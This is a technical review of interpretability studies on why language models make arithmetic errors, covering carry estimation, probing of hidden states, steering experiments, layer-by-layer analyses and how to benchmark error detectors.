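The problems are hard where the rule predicts, but the models' accuracies are too high for the strict version of the rule, in which a model ignores the units column. Such a model couldn't tell the two kinds of sum apart, so it would add a carry equally often in both. Adding the carry is right in the first row and wrong in the second, so each model's two accuracies would add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma, so both models must have some information about the units column.

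A noisy estimate of the carry potential would produce this pattern. With a noise level of 0.05, the estimate can't distinguish a units sum of 9 from 10, but it can often distinguish 2 from 17. If Qwen3-4B's noise level also applied to these models, the formula would give accuracies of about 68% with a carry from the units and 76% without one. Both are much closer to the results than 50% is, although Qwen3-4B's noise level comes from a different kind of sum.

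Overall accuracy is also higher than the strict rule allows. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that the rule would get 97.4% of the first digits right with two operands, but they treated the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. A sum of 9 is the most common and occurs for one random pair in ten, so the rule should get only about 95% right. Gemma-7B got 97.1%, and Baeumel and colleagues report 98.8% for Gemma-2-9B in the later version of the study.

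Their probes give the strict rule only weak support. At the step where Mistral and Gemma write the hundreds digit, a linear probe read the units digit of the result with less than 24% accuracy at every layer. But guessing would score about 10%, and a model can roughly represent whether the units column is large without a readable units digit.

One clear advantage of the lookahead account is that it derives the decline with more operands from the arithmetic itself, since larger possible carries leave more raw sums undecided. Without fitting any parameters, Baeumel and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the first digit should fall from 93% with three operands to 88% with four and 83% with five. They also tested the account beyond the small models, on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, which write three digits per token. Both had trouble when a carry came from two columns beyond the token they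 were writing.

The accounts are more similar than they look. Suppose a model used the exact raw sum of the next column and replaced everything further right with its average. For three operands with random digits, the error in its estimate of the carry potential would have a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise level that Wen and colleagues fitted. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that much of the "noise" could come from the columns the model ignores. For four and five operands, this calculation gives about 0.06, far below the fitted 0.12 and 0.25, so something else must also get worse as operands are added.

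### Digit regions and the paths between them

Wen and colleagues arrived at the carry potential by mapping the last layer's hidden states in Qwen3-4B. Each state contains 2,560 numbers, so they drew the map in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The map has ten regions, one for each digit the model writes, in order from 0 to 9. Within each region, the states form separate groups according to the input carry. For example, a 4 from a raw sum of 3 and a carry of 1 is in a different group from a 4 from a raw sum of 4 and no carry.

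States whose raw sums end in the same digit lie along a path that crosses several regions. For a raw sum of 3, the path starts in the region for 3, where the carry is 0, passes through the region for 4, where the carry is 1, and ends in the region for 5, where the carry is 2. The carry potential rises steadily along this path. Most correct answers come from states in dense groups well inside a region, while most errors come from states in the sparse stretches near a border. For example, a state with a carry potential of 1.96 should lie in the region for 4 but may fall just across the border in the region for 5.

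Flat maps of high-dimensional data can show shapes that aren't in the data, so the researchers checked theirs in several ways. A second mapping method, t-SNE, gave a similar picture. Principal component analysis showed the digit regions but not the carry groups, and its two directions captured only 18% of the variation. Distances between the full hidden states changed with the carry potential as the map suggests, except for raw sums ending in 8 or 9, where the path would have to run from the region for 9 to the region for 0.

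Those two regions are far apart, and Wen and colleagues say this is why few errors turn a 9 into a 0. This seems to conflict with the rough circle that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, but their experiment used only first digits from 2 to 9, so it couldn't show whether the circle closes.

Some of these findings are expected at the last layer, where the researchers looked. States there have to separate by digit because the model is about to score the digits, and changes of digit have to happen at the borders. The carry groups are more informative, since the model could write the right digit without separating a 4 with a carry from a 4 without one.

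### Why correctness is hard to read

The map helps explain why the probes differ in accuracy. The probe for the model's own digit only has to identify which region a state is in, and it reached 98.8%. The probe for the correct digit reached 94.9%, because it also has to distinguish the states in the region for 5 whose correct digit is 4. The path makes this possible, since a state that has crossed into the wrong region still carries signs of its raw sum and lies close to the region it came from.

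A probe for correctness has a harder task, and it reached only 82.4%. Errors lie on both sides of every border between neighbouring digits, mixed with correct answers that were nearly wrong. Wen and colleagues' logistic regression has only one flat boundary for a yes-or-no question, so it can't separate the areas near the borders from the interiors of the ten digit regions.

Most of Sun and colleagues' detectors scored above 90% on three-digit addition, but none of them had to separate all errors from all right answers with one flat boundary. Their sums were also simpler, because with two operands the carry is 0 or 1 and there is only one threshold to miss. With three operands there are two thresholds, and a 5 in place of a 4 can come from a carry of 1 instead of 0 or a carry of 2 instead of 1. The geometry gives good reasons to expect a lower score, but it doesn't show how much of the gap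 comes from the sums and how much from the probe. Running a pair of digit probes on the same balanced set of right and wrong answers would help separate the two.

### Pushing a hidden state from 4 to 5

If the path carries the information that decides the digit, moving a state along it should change what the model writes. For the steering test, Wen and colleagues took the average hidden state for a correct 4 with a carry of 1 and the average for a correct 5 with a carry of 2. Both groups have a raw sum ending in 3. The steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ points from the first average to the second and has length 1. They added $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to a last-layer hidden state and recorded the value of $\alpha$ at which the preferred digit changed. They describe four example states:

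| Correct digit | Digit written | Carry potential | Push needed to change the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | about +0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | about −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | about +0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | about −0.5 |

The two wrong answers needed smaller pushes than the two right ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that a continuous, carry-like direction governs the decision.

The test supports a weaker claim. At this point in the network, only a rescaling step and the unembedding remain. Apart from the rescaling, the model's preference for 5 over 4 is

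$$g = (\mathbf{u}_5 - \mathbf{u}_4)^{\top}\mathbf{x},$$

where $\mathbf{u}_4$ and $\mathbf{u}_5$ are the fixed unembedding vectors of the two digits. A push of $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ changes $g$ by $\alpha(\mathbf{u}_5 - \mathbf{u}_4)^{\top}\mathbf{v}$, which is the same amount for every state. The push a state needs is then just its original value of $g$, divided by a constant. The same ordering could be read from the digit scores without any steering. So the experiment shows that these wrong answers were close calls, but it can't show what made them close.

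A second problem is that the vector changes two things at once, from 4 to 5 and from a carry of 1 to a carry of 2. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside models, shows that this can mislead. One of its tests swaps internal states between two additions to find where a model represents the carry from the units. The signal that seemed to be the carry was probably the tens digit of the answer, because the two always changed together in the chosen examples. The method failed completely on random examples, where the two were independent.

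A better test would apply the same vector to a different raw sum. It should turn a 7 into an 8 if it adds a carry, but not if it only favours 5 over 4. Intervening in earlier layers would also be more informative, since the carry is readable well before the last layer.

An experiment by Baeumel and colleagues comes closer to this. They gave Gemma-2-9B the sum 347 + 231 = 578, in which no column produces a carry. In layers 28 to 31, they replaced the activity of neurons associated with the tens digit with the activity from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens column does produce a carry. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit (here 5) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit (here 6) rose by 48.8 points. Neither answer has 6 as its hundreds digit, so the intervention must have transferred something that acts like a carry rather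 than simply copying a finished digit.

This is better evidence that a carry signal affects the digit, but it comes from a different model and doesn't show that the signal is continuous. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, concluded that carries probably pass through mechanisms separate from the neurons for individual digits, so the signal's location is also uncertain. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't traced the full computation.

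### Multiplication breaks the pattern

Long multiplication also ends with adding columns and passing on carries, so it might produce the same errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested this on five small models with 16,991 multiplications, from single digits up to three digits by four. They fitted the noise formula to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers. The best fit had a noise level of 0.13 and an R² of −1.74, which means that the curve fits worse than a flat line at the average error rate.

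Carries can be much larger in multiplication than in addition. When three numbers are added, the carry potential is always below 3. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds two products of 81 and a carry of 8 from the units column, for a total of 170, so the carry potential of the hundreds column is about 17. A model that estimates such a quantity must first compute the products, and its estimate can fall on the wrong side of many more thresholds. Multiplication accuracy was still generally lower on problems with more carries, but closeness to a threshold did not predict the errors.

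Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B wrote a wrong tens digit, the digit had the same parity as the correct one in 92.7% of 3,542 cases. Random errors would preserve parity 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. A carry that is one too high or too low always changes the parity, even when a 9 becomes a 0, so at most 7.3% of these errors can be off-by-one errors of the kind that dominate addition.

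Errors in the highest columns looked more like those in addition. In the ten-thousands column, 64% of errors were off by one, and in the hundred-thousands column, 85% were. However, only the largest products have these columns, and there are fewer errors to count.

The parity effect is strong in just one of the five models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products fully correct |
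|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma were at chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these models may be too inaccurate to show any pattern. However, Qwen3.5-2B showed the pattern despite low accuracy. It got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity.

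Their explanation is that the model represents numbers partly as repeating waves, and that the wave distinguishing odd from even stays intact when the model loses the exact digit. They analysed only the written answers, so this remains a hypothesis until someone probes the hidden states for parity. They also counted wrong digits throughout each answer, whereas Wen and colleagues stopped at the first wrong digit. Some of the wrong tens digits may therefore result from earlier mistakes, although it isn't obvious why errors caused this way would preserve parity.

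## Which stage of the computation goes wrong

If a model answers 123 + 392 + 136 with 551 instead of 651, the wrong hundreds digit could come from a failure at any of four stages. In the hundreds column, the raw sum of the digits is 5 and the carry from the tens column is 1.

| Stage | A failure that gives 5 instead of 6 | Main evidence about the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the operands | 392 registers as 292, so the raw sum is 4 | Intervention on number vectors, at a small scale |
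| Summing the column | 1 + 3 + 1 comes out as 4 | Decoding with probes |
| Estimating the carry | The carry potential of 1.51 comes out as 0.97, so the carry is 0 | Error patterns, decoding, and one intervention on neurons |
| Choosing the digit | The raw sum and carry are right, but 5 scores higher than 6 | Decoding, and steering towards a known answer |

All four failures produce the same wrong digit, so the answer alone doesn't show which one occurred. The stages also come from school arithmetic, and a model doesn't have to compute in this order or keep the steps separate.

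### Imprecise operands explain few errors

Kadlčík and colleagues studied models that have one input vector for each whole number from 0 to 999. An imprecise vector for 392 could cause errors in any problem containing that number. The researchers counted a number as misrepresented if their wave-based probe read the wrong value from its vector. They calculated how many of each model's errors involved a misrepresented operand.

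| Model | Additions wrong | Share of these with a misread operand | Subtractions wrong | Share of these with a misread operand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

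These shares need to be compared with how often a misread number appears in all the problems. For Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The additions used operands from 1 to 499, so 4 is the only misread number that appears in them. It appears in 0.4% of the pairs, and those pairs account for 4.6% of the errors, more than eleven times their share of the problems. In subtraction, where operands went up to 999, pairs with a misread number make up 0.6% of the problems but only 0.39% of the errors. Imprecise vectors therefore seem to matter for this model's additions but not for its subtractions, and even in addition 95% of the errors have another cause. The OLMo shares are larger, but the probe also misreads more numbers in some of these models, so some of the overlap is coincidence.

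The researchers also tried to repair the four vectors by keeping the probe fixed and adjusting the vectors until it read them correctly. On problems with one of the four numbers as an operand or as the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplication. Because this is an intervention, it supports the claim that imprecise vectors help cause errors. But most of the errors remained, and Kadlčík and colleagues call the scale anecdotal. The repair may also have made the four numbers easier to write as answers, not just easier to read as operands, because many small models use the same vectors to read numbers and to score possible answers.

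Models that read single digits have only ten such vectors, which leaves less room for this problem. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues could read the operand digits at layer 5, well before they could read the correct digit of the result. The results of Baeumel and colleagues are more informative because they don't depend on a probe. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B rarely got the hundreds digit wrong unless the tens digits added up to 9. Sums whose tens digits add up to 9 require the same digit reading and column addition as the others, so errors in those two stages can't explain much of the drop in accuracy. With ten-digit numbers, though, the model also has to find the right digit in each operand, and this could fail more often.

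### The raw sum is readable in most errors

Wen and colleagues assumed that the model usually adds the column correctly. To check this, they trained an MLP probe to read the full raw sum, a number from 0 to 27, from Qwen3-4B's last layer just before the fifth digit of the answer. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong digits, the probe was correct 89.35% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for guessing. Even if all the probe's mistakes fell on wrong digits, it would still have read the raw sum correctly for 79% of those digits.

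The probe's task was also harder than necessary, because only the last digit of the raw sum affects the digit the model is about to write. Mistaking a raw sum of 13 for 23 counts as a probe error, but it couldn't cause a wrong digit at this position.

Decoding the raw sum with a probe doesn't show that the model used it. An off-by-one error could also come from a raw sum that is itself off by one, such as adding 7, 9 and 2 to get 19. The best argument against this explanation is that off-by-one errors are concentrated where the carry potential is close to a whole number. A slip in adding 7, 9 and 2 should be about equally likely whatever digits are in the columns to the right.

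### Replacing a probe's reading with the true value

Wen and colleagues tested whether the model's errors come from the raw sum or the carry. One probe read the last digit of the raw sum from the last layer, and another estimated the carry potential, which the researchers rounded down to get a carry. They added this carry to the digit, kept the last digit of the result, and used it to replace the model's digit wherever it differed from the model's. They then repeated the test with the true value in place of one of the probe readings.

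| Raw sum from | Carry from | All digits right | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits left intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Probe | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| Probe | True value | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True value | Probe | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Without any correction, 86.26% of Qwen3-4B's digits were right. Using the true carry improved accuracy more than using the true raw sum, and Wen and colleagues conclude that noise in the carry potential is the main cause of arithmetic errors.

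The test doesn't support this conclusion well. When the true carry is used, the final digit is right exactly when the raw-sum probe is right. The 69.3% is therefore the raw-sum probe's accuracy on digits the model got wrong, which is close to the carry probe's 65.4% on the same digits. The probes differ clearly only on digits the model got right, where the raw-sum probe was 99.0% accurate and the carry probe 94.6%.

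About 86% of the model's digits were already right, so that difference adds about 3.8 percentage points to overall accuracy, while the difference on wrong digits adds only about 0.5. (These sum to about 4.3 points, not the reported 5.5. The figures for corrected and intact digits imply an overall accuracy of about 95% with the true carry, not 96.0%.) Most of the advantage therefore comes from digits the model already had right, so it isn't evidence of why the model gets other digits wrong.

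If we assume the combined reading is right only when both probes are right, the figures also give a rough breakdown of the model's wrong digits. Both probes were right for 42% of them, neither for 8%, only the raw-sum probe for 27%, and only the carry probe for 23%, so the cases where exactly one probe was wrong split almost evenly between the two quantities.

The choice of probe also made the carry harder to read accurately. The carry probe estimated a continuous quantity, so a small error near a whole number could change the resulting carry. At the fifth digit, rounding down such an estimate gave the correct carry 92.08% of the time, compared with 96.84% for a probe that classified the carry directly.

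The carry is still the most likely source of most errors in long additions, even though the raw-sum probe failed on 31% of the wrong digits. It probably failed because the probes read the last layer, where the output digit is nearly settled. If a column has a raw sum of 3 and a carry of 1, and the model writes 5 instead of 4, the hidden state lies among states that produce a 5. Many of those states have a raw sum of 4 and a carry of 1, so a probe can easily read a raw sum of 4 even if the model added the column correctly. The evidence for the carry comes mainly from the location and size of the errors, and the substitution test adds little.

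### Errors that don't come from the carry

About 7% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits at the fifth position were off by more than one. The model could make such an error by adding the column incorrectly or by using a digit from the wrong column of an operand.

Wen and colleagues also divided the errors by whether the raw-sum probe was correct. When the probe was correct, the hidden states lay near the borders between neighbouring digits. When it was wrong, they were scattered over more distant regions and followed no common path. The researchers interpret these errors as a separate kind of failure.

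The two ways of dividing the errors can give different results, because a wrong raw sum can also produce an off-by-one error. A probe is also more likely to be wrong about an unusual hidden state, so sorting errors by the probe's mistakes would group unusual states together even if they had no common cause. The scatter is a reason to doubt that the carry explains all the errors, but it can't be used to reliably estimate how often column addition fails.

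### Did the model lose a correct result?

The last stage turns the raw sum and carry into a digit. Wen and colleagues' formula places the noise before this stage, in the estimate of the carry potential, and treats the rounding as exact. But they write in their conclusion that models often hold a correct carry potential and fail when they select the digit. A model would have to estimate the carry better to avoid errors from a noisy estimate, but would only have to use its estimate better to avoid errors in selecting the digit.

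*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* examines the output of models that write results up to 999 as a single token. Its probe gives every number $n$ from 0 to 999 a score, which is a sum of sine waves:

$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_k (\mathbf{w}_k^{\top}\mathbf{x})\, a_k \sin(f_k n + \phi_k).$$

Training sets the frequency $f_k$, height $a_k$ and shift $\phi_k$ of each wave. The hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ determines the weight of each wave, and the probe returns the number at which the weighted waves have the highest sum.

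The researchers trained probes to read the correct result of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes found the correct result more often when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. In a smaller Llama model, the final hidden states showed a clearer wave pattern for addition than for multiplication, which the model got right less often. The researchers suggest that a model's accuracy may depend on how well it maintains this pattern.

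A probe for the correct result may be less accurate on wrong answers simply because the hidden state represents another number, not because its waves are less regular. If the correct result is 418, for example, the probe will fail on a hidden state that contains a perfectly clean wave pattern for 408. Accurate addition doesn't always require clean waves, at least in the input. Kadlčík and colleagues found little wave structure in the number vectors of OLMo 2 32B, which got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

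Sometimes the correct result could be read from an earlier layer, even though the model didn't write it. In Llama 3.2 3B, this happened in 56.8% of subtraction errors, 26.3% of multiplication errors and 94.4% of division errors. These figures suggest that the model loses a result it has already computed, but the test was loose, because a correct reading at any one layer was enough. The subtraction figure also comes from very few errors, since the model got 99.8% of subtraction problems right.

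Removing layers gave more direct evidence. The researchers identified layers after which a correct result often stopped being readable. Deleting these layers one at a time improved accuracy in four of six tests. One deletion raised accuracy in multiplication from 90.38% to 92.91%, and each of the three deletions in division removed between 27% and 64% of the errors. The model had solved only 5.9% of the divisions, so these reductions would raise its accuracy to between 31% and 66%. Such large gains suggest that the model could already do many of the divisions and failed for another reason, perhaps to do with the form of the answer. The researchers warn against using this as a general method, because the correct result was rarely readable in the lower layers they removed.

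Their steering test used the true answer. For each number $y$, they constructed a vector $\mathbf{e}_y$ that the probe read as $y$. Where the model was going to answer wrongly, they mixed the vector for the correct result into the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \alpha\mathbf{h} + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{e}_y.$$

This steering corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors, depending on the model and layer. The researchers needed the true answer to choose the vector and to decide which cases to steer. They reported results for the best value of $\alpha$ at each layer. When $\alpha$ is 0, the supplied answer completely replaces the hidden state.

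The test shows that the later layers can turn a number in wave form into a written answer, at least sometimes, but not that an irregular wave pattern caused the original errors. Testing that would require cleaning up the waves of whatever number the hidden state already represents, without using the correct answer. The successful corrections also came from multiplication and division, so they provide little evidence about carry errors, the main kind of error in addition.

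### The jump at layer 24

Probing each layer might show the order in which the stages occur. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, probes for the raw sum, the correct digit and the model's own digit stayed near chance through layer 23 and improved abruptly at layer 24. The error in reading the carry potential dropped at the same layer. The probe for the input carry was less regular in the middle layers, then peaked with the others.

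The map of hidden states also changed at this point. Until layer 23, the states formed ten large groups according to the digit the model had just written, each containing ten smaller groups. At layer 24, these groups merged into a single oval, which later separated into the paths for the different raw sums.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the model works out the raw sum and the carry at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one fails first. If one had become readable several layers before the other, researchers could have looked for errors that began in the layers between.

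The choice of digit does seem to come later. Wen and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to an earlier layer as if it were the last. Between layers 24 and 29, trained probes could read the digits well but the logit lens could not. The logit lens caught up with the probes from layer 30. The model therefore seems to work out a digit and then take several more layers to convert it into a form the unembedding can score.

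An error could begin before or during this conversion. The published accuracy curves combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show which. A better test would follow only the wrong answers from layer to layer. If a probe for the model's own digit already returned the wrong digit at layer 24, the error would have to come from the earlier computation.

Wen and colleagues also trained probes for the carry on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Accuracy rose in sharp steps on the attention outputs, and accuracy on the feed-forward outputs mostly followed. This makes sense because estimating the carry potential requires combining the digits to the right with different weights, which attention can do. Rounding that estimate down requires a sudden change at each whole number, which a feed-forward block can approximate. The result shows where the carry becomes readable,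 but it doesn't by itself show that the attention blocks cause the errors.

### Four stages in Llama-3-8B

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) uses linear probes and the logit lens to propose a clearer sequence of stages for the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Stage | What becomes readable | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the problem | Whether it has the form a + b, b + a or a + a, where a is larger than b | Around 14 for four-digit numbers |
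| Carries and sums | The carry in each column, and the sum within a range of ten | Nearly perfect by 19 |
| Digits of the result | Hundreds, tens and units | High accuracy after about 28 |
| Output | The correct answer has the highest score | First reached between 23 and 31 |

In the results, the last stage peaks at layer 30, where the correct answer first became the top-ranked answer in 45.4% of 1,000 problems, but the later analysis puts the peak at layer 28.

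The order of the second and third stages is doubtful. The probe for sums only had to distinguish ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which amounts to reading the units digit. It could do this almost perfectly at layer 19, yet the probe for the units digit needed about nine more layers. The training data may explain this. Each set of ten sums had 4,000 examples, while the digit probes had only 1,000 problems with results anywhere in the three-digit range, which may have made the digits harder to learn to read.

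The sequence also mostly describes successful addition. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 99.7% of three-digit sums right, and the probes predicted true values without separating right answers from wrong ones. A stage where information becomes readable in correct answers isn't necessarily where errors arise. Yan acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and that interventions would be needed to test whether the model depends on these quantities.

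### What interventions add

Earlier studies had used interventions to trace arithmetic through a model. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, worked mainly with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They ran the model on one problem and saved the output of a single attention or feed-forward block. They then ran it on a second problem, inserted the saved output, and measured how far the model's prediction shifted towards the first problem's answer. At the last token, the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the feed-forward blocks around layer 20 had large effects.

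To find out what these blocks contribute, the researchers chose pairs with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the later feed-forward blocks fell sharply, while the effect of attention hardly changed. Attention therefore seems to bring in the operands, which the feed-forward blocks then use to produce the result. This supports the broad order of the stages with evidence beyond decoding. It doesn't necessarily contradict the early carry signal in Qwen's attention outputs, because each operand was a single token in GPT-J, so there were no separate columns to combine.

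GPT-J solved fewer than 10% of problems with three operands, so Stolfo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, on such problems until it solved about 40%. The later feed-forward blocks at the last token had a strong effect only after this training. This suggests that the model had previously lacked a way to compute the result, although training may have changed other parts of the process too.

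*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied these feed-forward blocks in Llama-3-8B and three other models. It found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many such small contributions add up to the answer. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the matching problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

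This is a useful check on Yan's sequence, which comes from a version of the same model. Pattern-detecting neurons could produce the right sum without first computing a raw sum and a carry for each column, even if a probe can read both. The interventions show that reading carries with a probe isn't enough to establish that the model uses these steps, though they don't rule the steps out.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. On average, the wrong answers had more matching neurons, not fewer as the researchers first suspected, but together those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. The researchers did not intervene on the model in this comparison, and some difference in support is almost inevitable, because a model answers wrongly when another number gets a higher score.

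The researchers identified the important neurons in Llama using only problems it had solved, with each operand and result written as a single token. They warn that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently. Qwen3-4B splits numbers this way, so we can't infer from Llama's neurons whether Qwen's carry errors begin in the estimate or in the choice of digit.

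## Whether a probe detects an error or a hard problem

A detector with 90% accuracy on a balanced test set may only be distinguishing hard sums from easy ones. Sun and colleagues illustrate an error with 327 + 471, where the hundreds column has a carry potential of 0.98, just short of a carry. In another of their sums, 652 + 185, the carry potential is 1.37, far from any whole number. Anyone could guess from the operands alone which sum a model is more likely to get wrong.

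Addition errors are more common on certain kinds of problems. Wen and colleagues found that off-by-one errors cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. *AI-rithmetic* reports that a large proportion of mistakes fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment, the model shifts the digits of one operand sideways. In a close carry failure, it carries when a column totals 9 or doesn't carry when a column totals 10. A hidden state contains information about the operands, so a probe may learn to recognize problems with close carries. If most wrong answers in the test set come from these problems and most right answers don't, the probe will score well even if it has learned nothing about whether the model is making a mistake.

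Balancing the test set by correctness makes it easier for a probe that only detects hard problems to score well as an error detector. Suppose all of Gemma 2 2B's errors were on close carries from the tens column, meaning sums whose tens column totals 9 or 10. About 19% of random sums are close carries, and Gemma gets only 1% of all sums wrong, so it would still answer about 19 in 20 close carries correctly. In a balanced set, however, every wrong answer would be a close carry but only 18% of the right answers would be, so about 85% of the close carries in the set would be wrong. A rule that flags every close carry would then be 91% accurate, roughly as good as Sun and colleagues' detectors.

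This is the extreme case, and the real share of close carries could be much lower, because Sun and colleagues counted errors by digit place, not by carry. They also balanced the set by the hundreds digit Gemma wrote, which stops a probe from using that digit as a clue but doesn't control for the carries.

### What the operands alone could predict

Wen and colleagues' noise formula gives a similar estimate for Qwen3-4B. Let $d$ be the distance from the carry potential to the nearest whole number. The risk of a wrong carry is then about $Q(d/\sigma)$, so the best a reader of the operands can do is rank sums by $d$. For random digits, $d$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and integrating over that range gives

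$$\text{AUROC} \approx 1 - \frac{0.43\,\sigma}{0.5 - 0.40\,\sigma}.$$

At the fitted noise level of 0.05, the AUROC is 0.96, and the best threshold gives 91% accuracy on a balanced set. But matching Qwen3-4B's 14% digit error rate would require a noise level of about 0.17, which lowers the AUROC to 0.83 and the accuracy to 76%.

Wen and colleagues' correctness probe reached 82.41%, which lies between the two estimates. That score alone is therefore no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond difficulty, though both estimates assume that the noise formula is right.

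### Two sums with the same carry potential

The sums 327 + 471 and 316 + 482 both equal 798, have the hundreds digits 3 and 4, and have a carry potential of 0.98. Suppose a model incorrectly begins the first answer with an 8 and correctly begins the second with a 7. A difficulty reader that uses the raw sum and the carry potential must give both sums the same score, so it will either flag both and raise a false alarm or flag neither and miss the error. Its AUROC on pairs like this is 0.5, however well it does on the whole test set. A pair of digit probes can tell the sums apart if it returns 8 and 7 for the first and 7 and 7 for the second.

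Digit probes can also be open to the objection. A probe trained on a balanced set to predict the correct digit could learn to read the model's own digit and shift it by one whenever the carry looks close. If most close carries in the training set are errors, the shifted digit will usually be correct. But if the model correctly writes 7 as the first digit of 316 + 482, this shortcut would change it to 6. High accuracy on the correct digit in a balanced set is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, since part of it could come from detecting which sums are hard and in which direction the model tends to get them wrong.

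The objection makes sense only if an observer can judge difficulty from the problem, without running the model. Otherwise, because the model's answer to each sum is fixed, "difficult for this model on this sum" would mean the same as "wrong".

A problem's difficulty does not always match whether a model answers it correctly. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) rates the difficulty of mathematics problems with the help of a group of reference models. Qwen3-8B got one easy problem wrong, with a difficulty of 0.125, which asks for $(x+2)^2$ when $\sqrt{x+2} = 2$, although it chose the right option in all seven rewordings. It got a problem with a difficulty of 0.750 right, but chose the right option in only two of seven rewordings. A probe that predicted errors from difficulty alone would misjudge both original answers.

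### Baselines for an error detector

An error detector should be compared with three simpler predictors. The first uses only features of the operands, such as the raw sum, the carry potential and the number of operands. The second uses the model's own digit probabilities, since a small gap between the top two already suggests a possible error. The third is a text-only predictor trained on the same problems and labels as the probe. For a bare sum, the text is just the operands, so this predictor has the same information as the first but has to learn the useful features. In a word problem or a written solution, the text contains much more than the operands.

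Sun and colleagues report none of these. They compare their detectors with the 50% accuracy of always guessing the more common label. Their layer 5 test is a partial control, though. The operand digits were readable there, but error detectors in the early layers stayed near chance, so a small probe evidently doesn't learn to identify error-prone sums from the digits at that depth.

In the late layers, however, the model may have calculated the carry potential itself. The carry potential becomes readable in Qwen3-4B from layer 24 on, so a probe that reads those layers has access to a measure of difficulty without having to calculate it.

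Wen and colleagues come closest to an operand baseline with their error curve, which they use to explain the errors.

The digit probabilities could be as strong a baseline as the carry potential. If the model's estimate of the carry potential is close to a whole number, the top two digits should have similar probabilities. In the noise formula, the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so the distance from the estimate to the nearest whole number predicts mistakes exactly as well as the distance from the true value does. At a noise level of 0.05, both distances give an AUROC of 0.96.

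Neither distance shows whether a particular carry is wrong. A carry is wrong when the estimate and the true value lie on different sides of a whole number, so detecting the error requires both values. A pair of digit probes is meant to recover this information, which could let hidden states beat both baselines.

### A comparison with output confidence in arithmetic

One arithmetic study does compare probes with output confidence. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with two or three numbers of two or three digits. They wrote each problem in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Thirteen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters solved a median of 87.4% of the problems in digits, but only 36.4%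 in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

The researchers tested whether a model succeeds on a verbal problem when it uses the same neurons as for digits. They identified the 1% of neurons that contributed most to its answers in digits, then measured how much those neurons contributed to each verbal answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, they compared this measure with two correctness probes and two measures of confidence. The confidence measures were the average log-probability of the answer and entropy, which is low when one next token has nearly all the probability and high when several tokens share it.

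All five predictors went into one regression, and the researchers divided the explained variation in correctness among them.

| Format | Share explained by the shared neurons | Share explained by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The shared neurons matched or beat both probes in every format, and entropy, which needs no training and no access to hidden states, did at least as well as the shared neurons. But de Varda and colleagues had trained the probes on problems written in digits and then tested them on problems written in words, which put the probes at a disadvantage. The comparison doesn't show that entropy would outperform the probes if the training and test problems had the same form, as in Sun and colleagues' main experiments.

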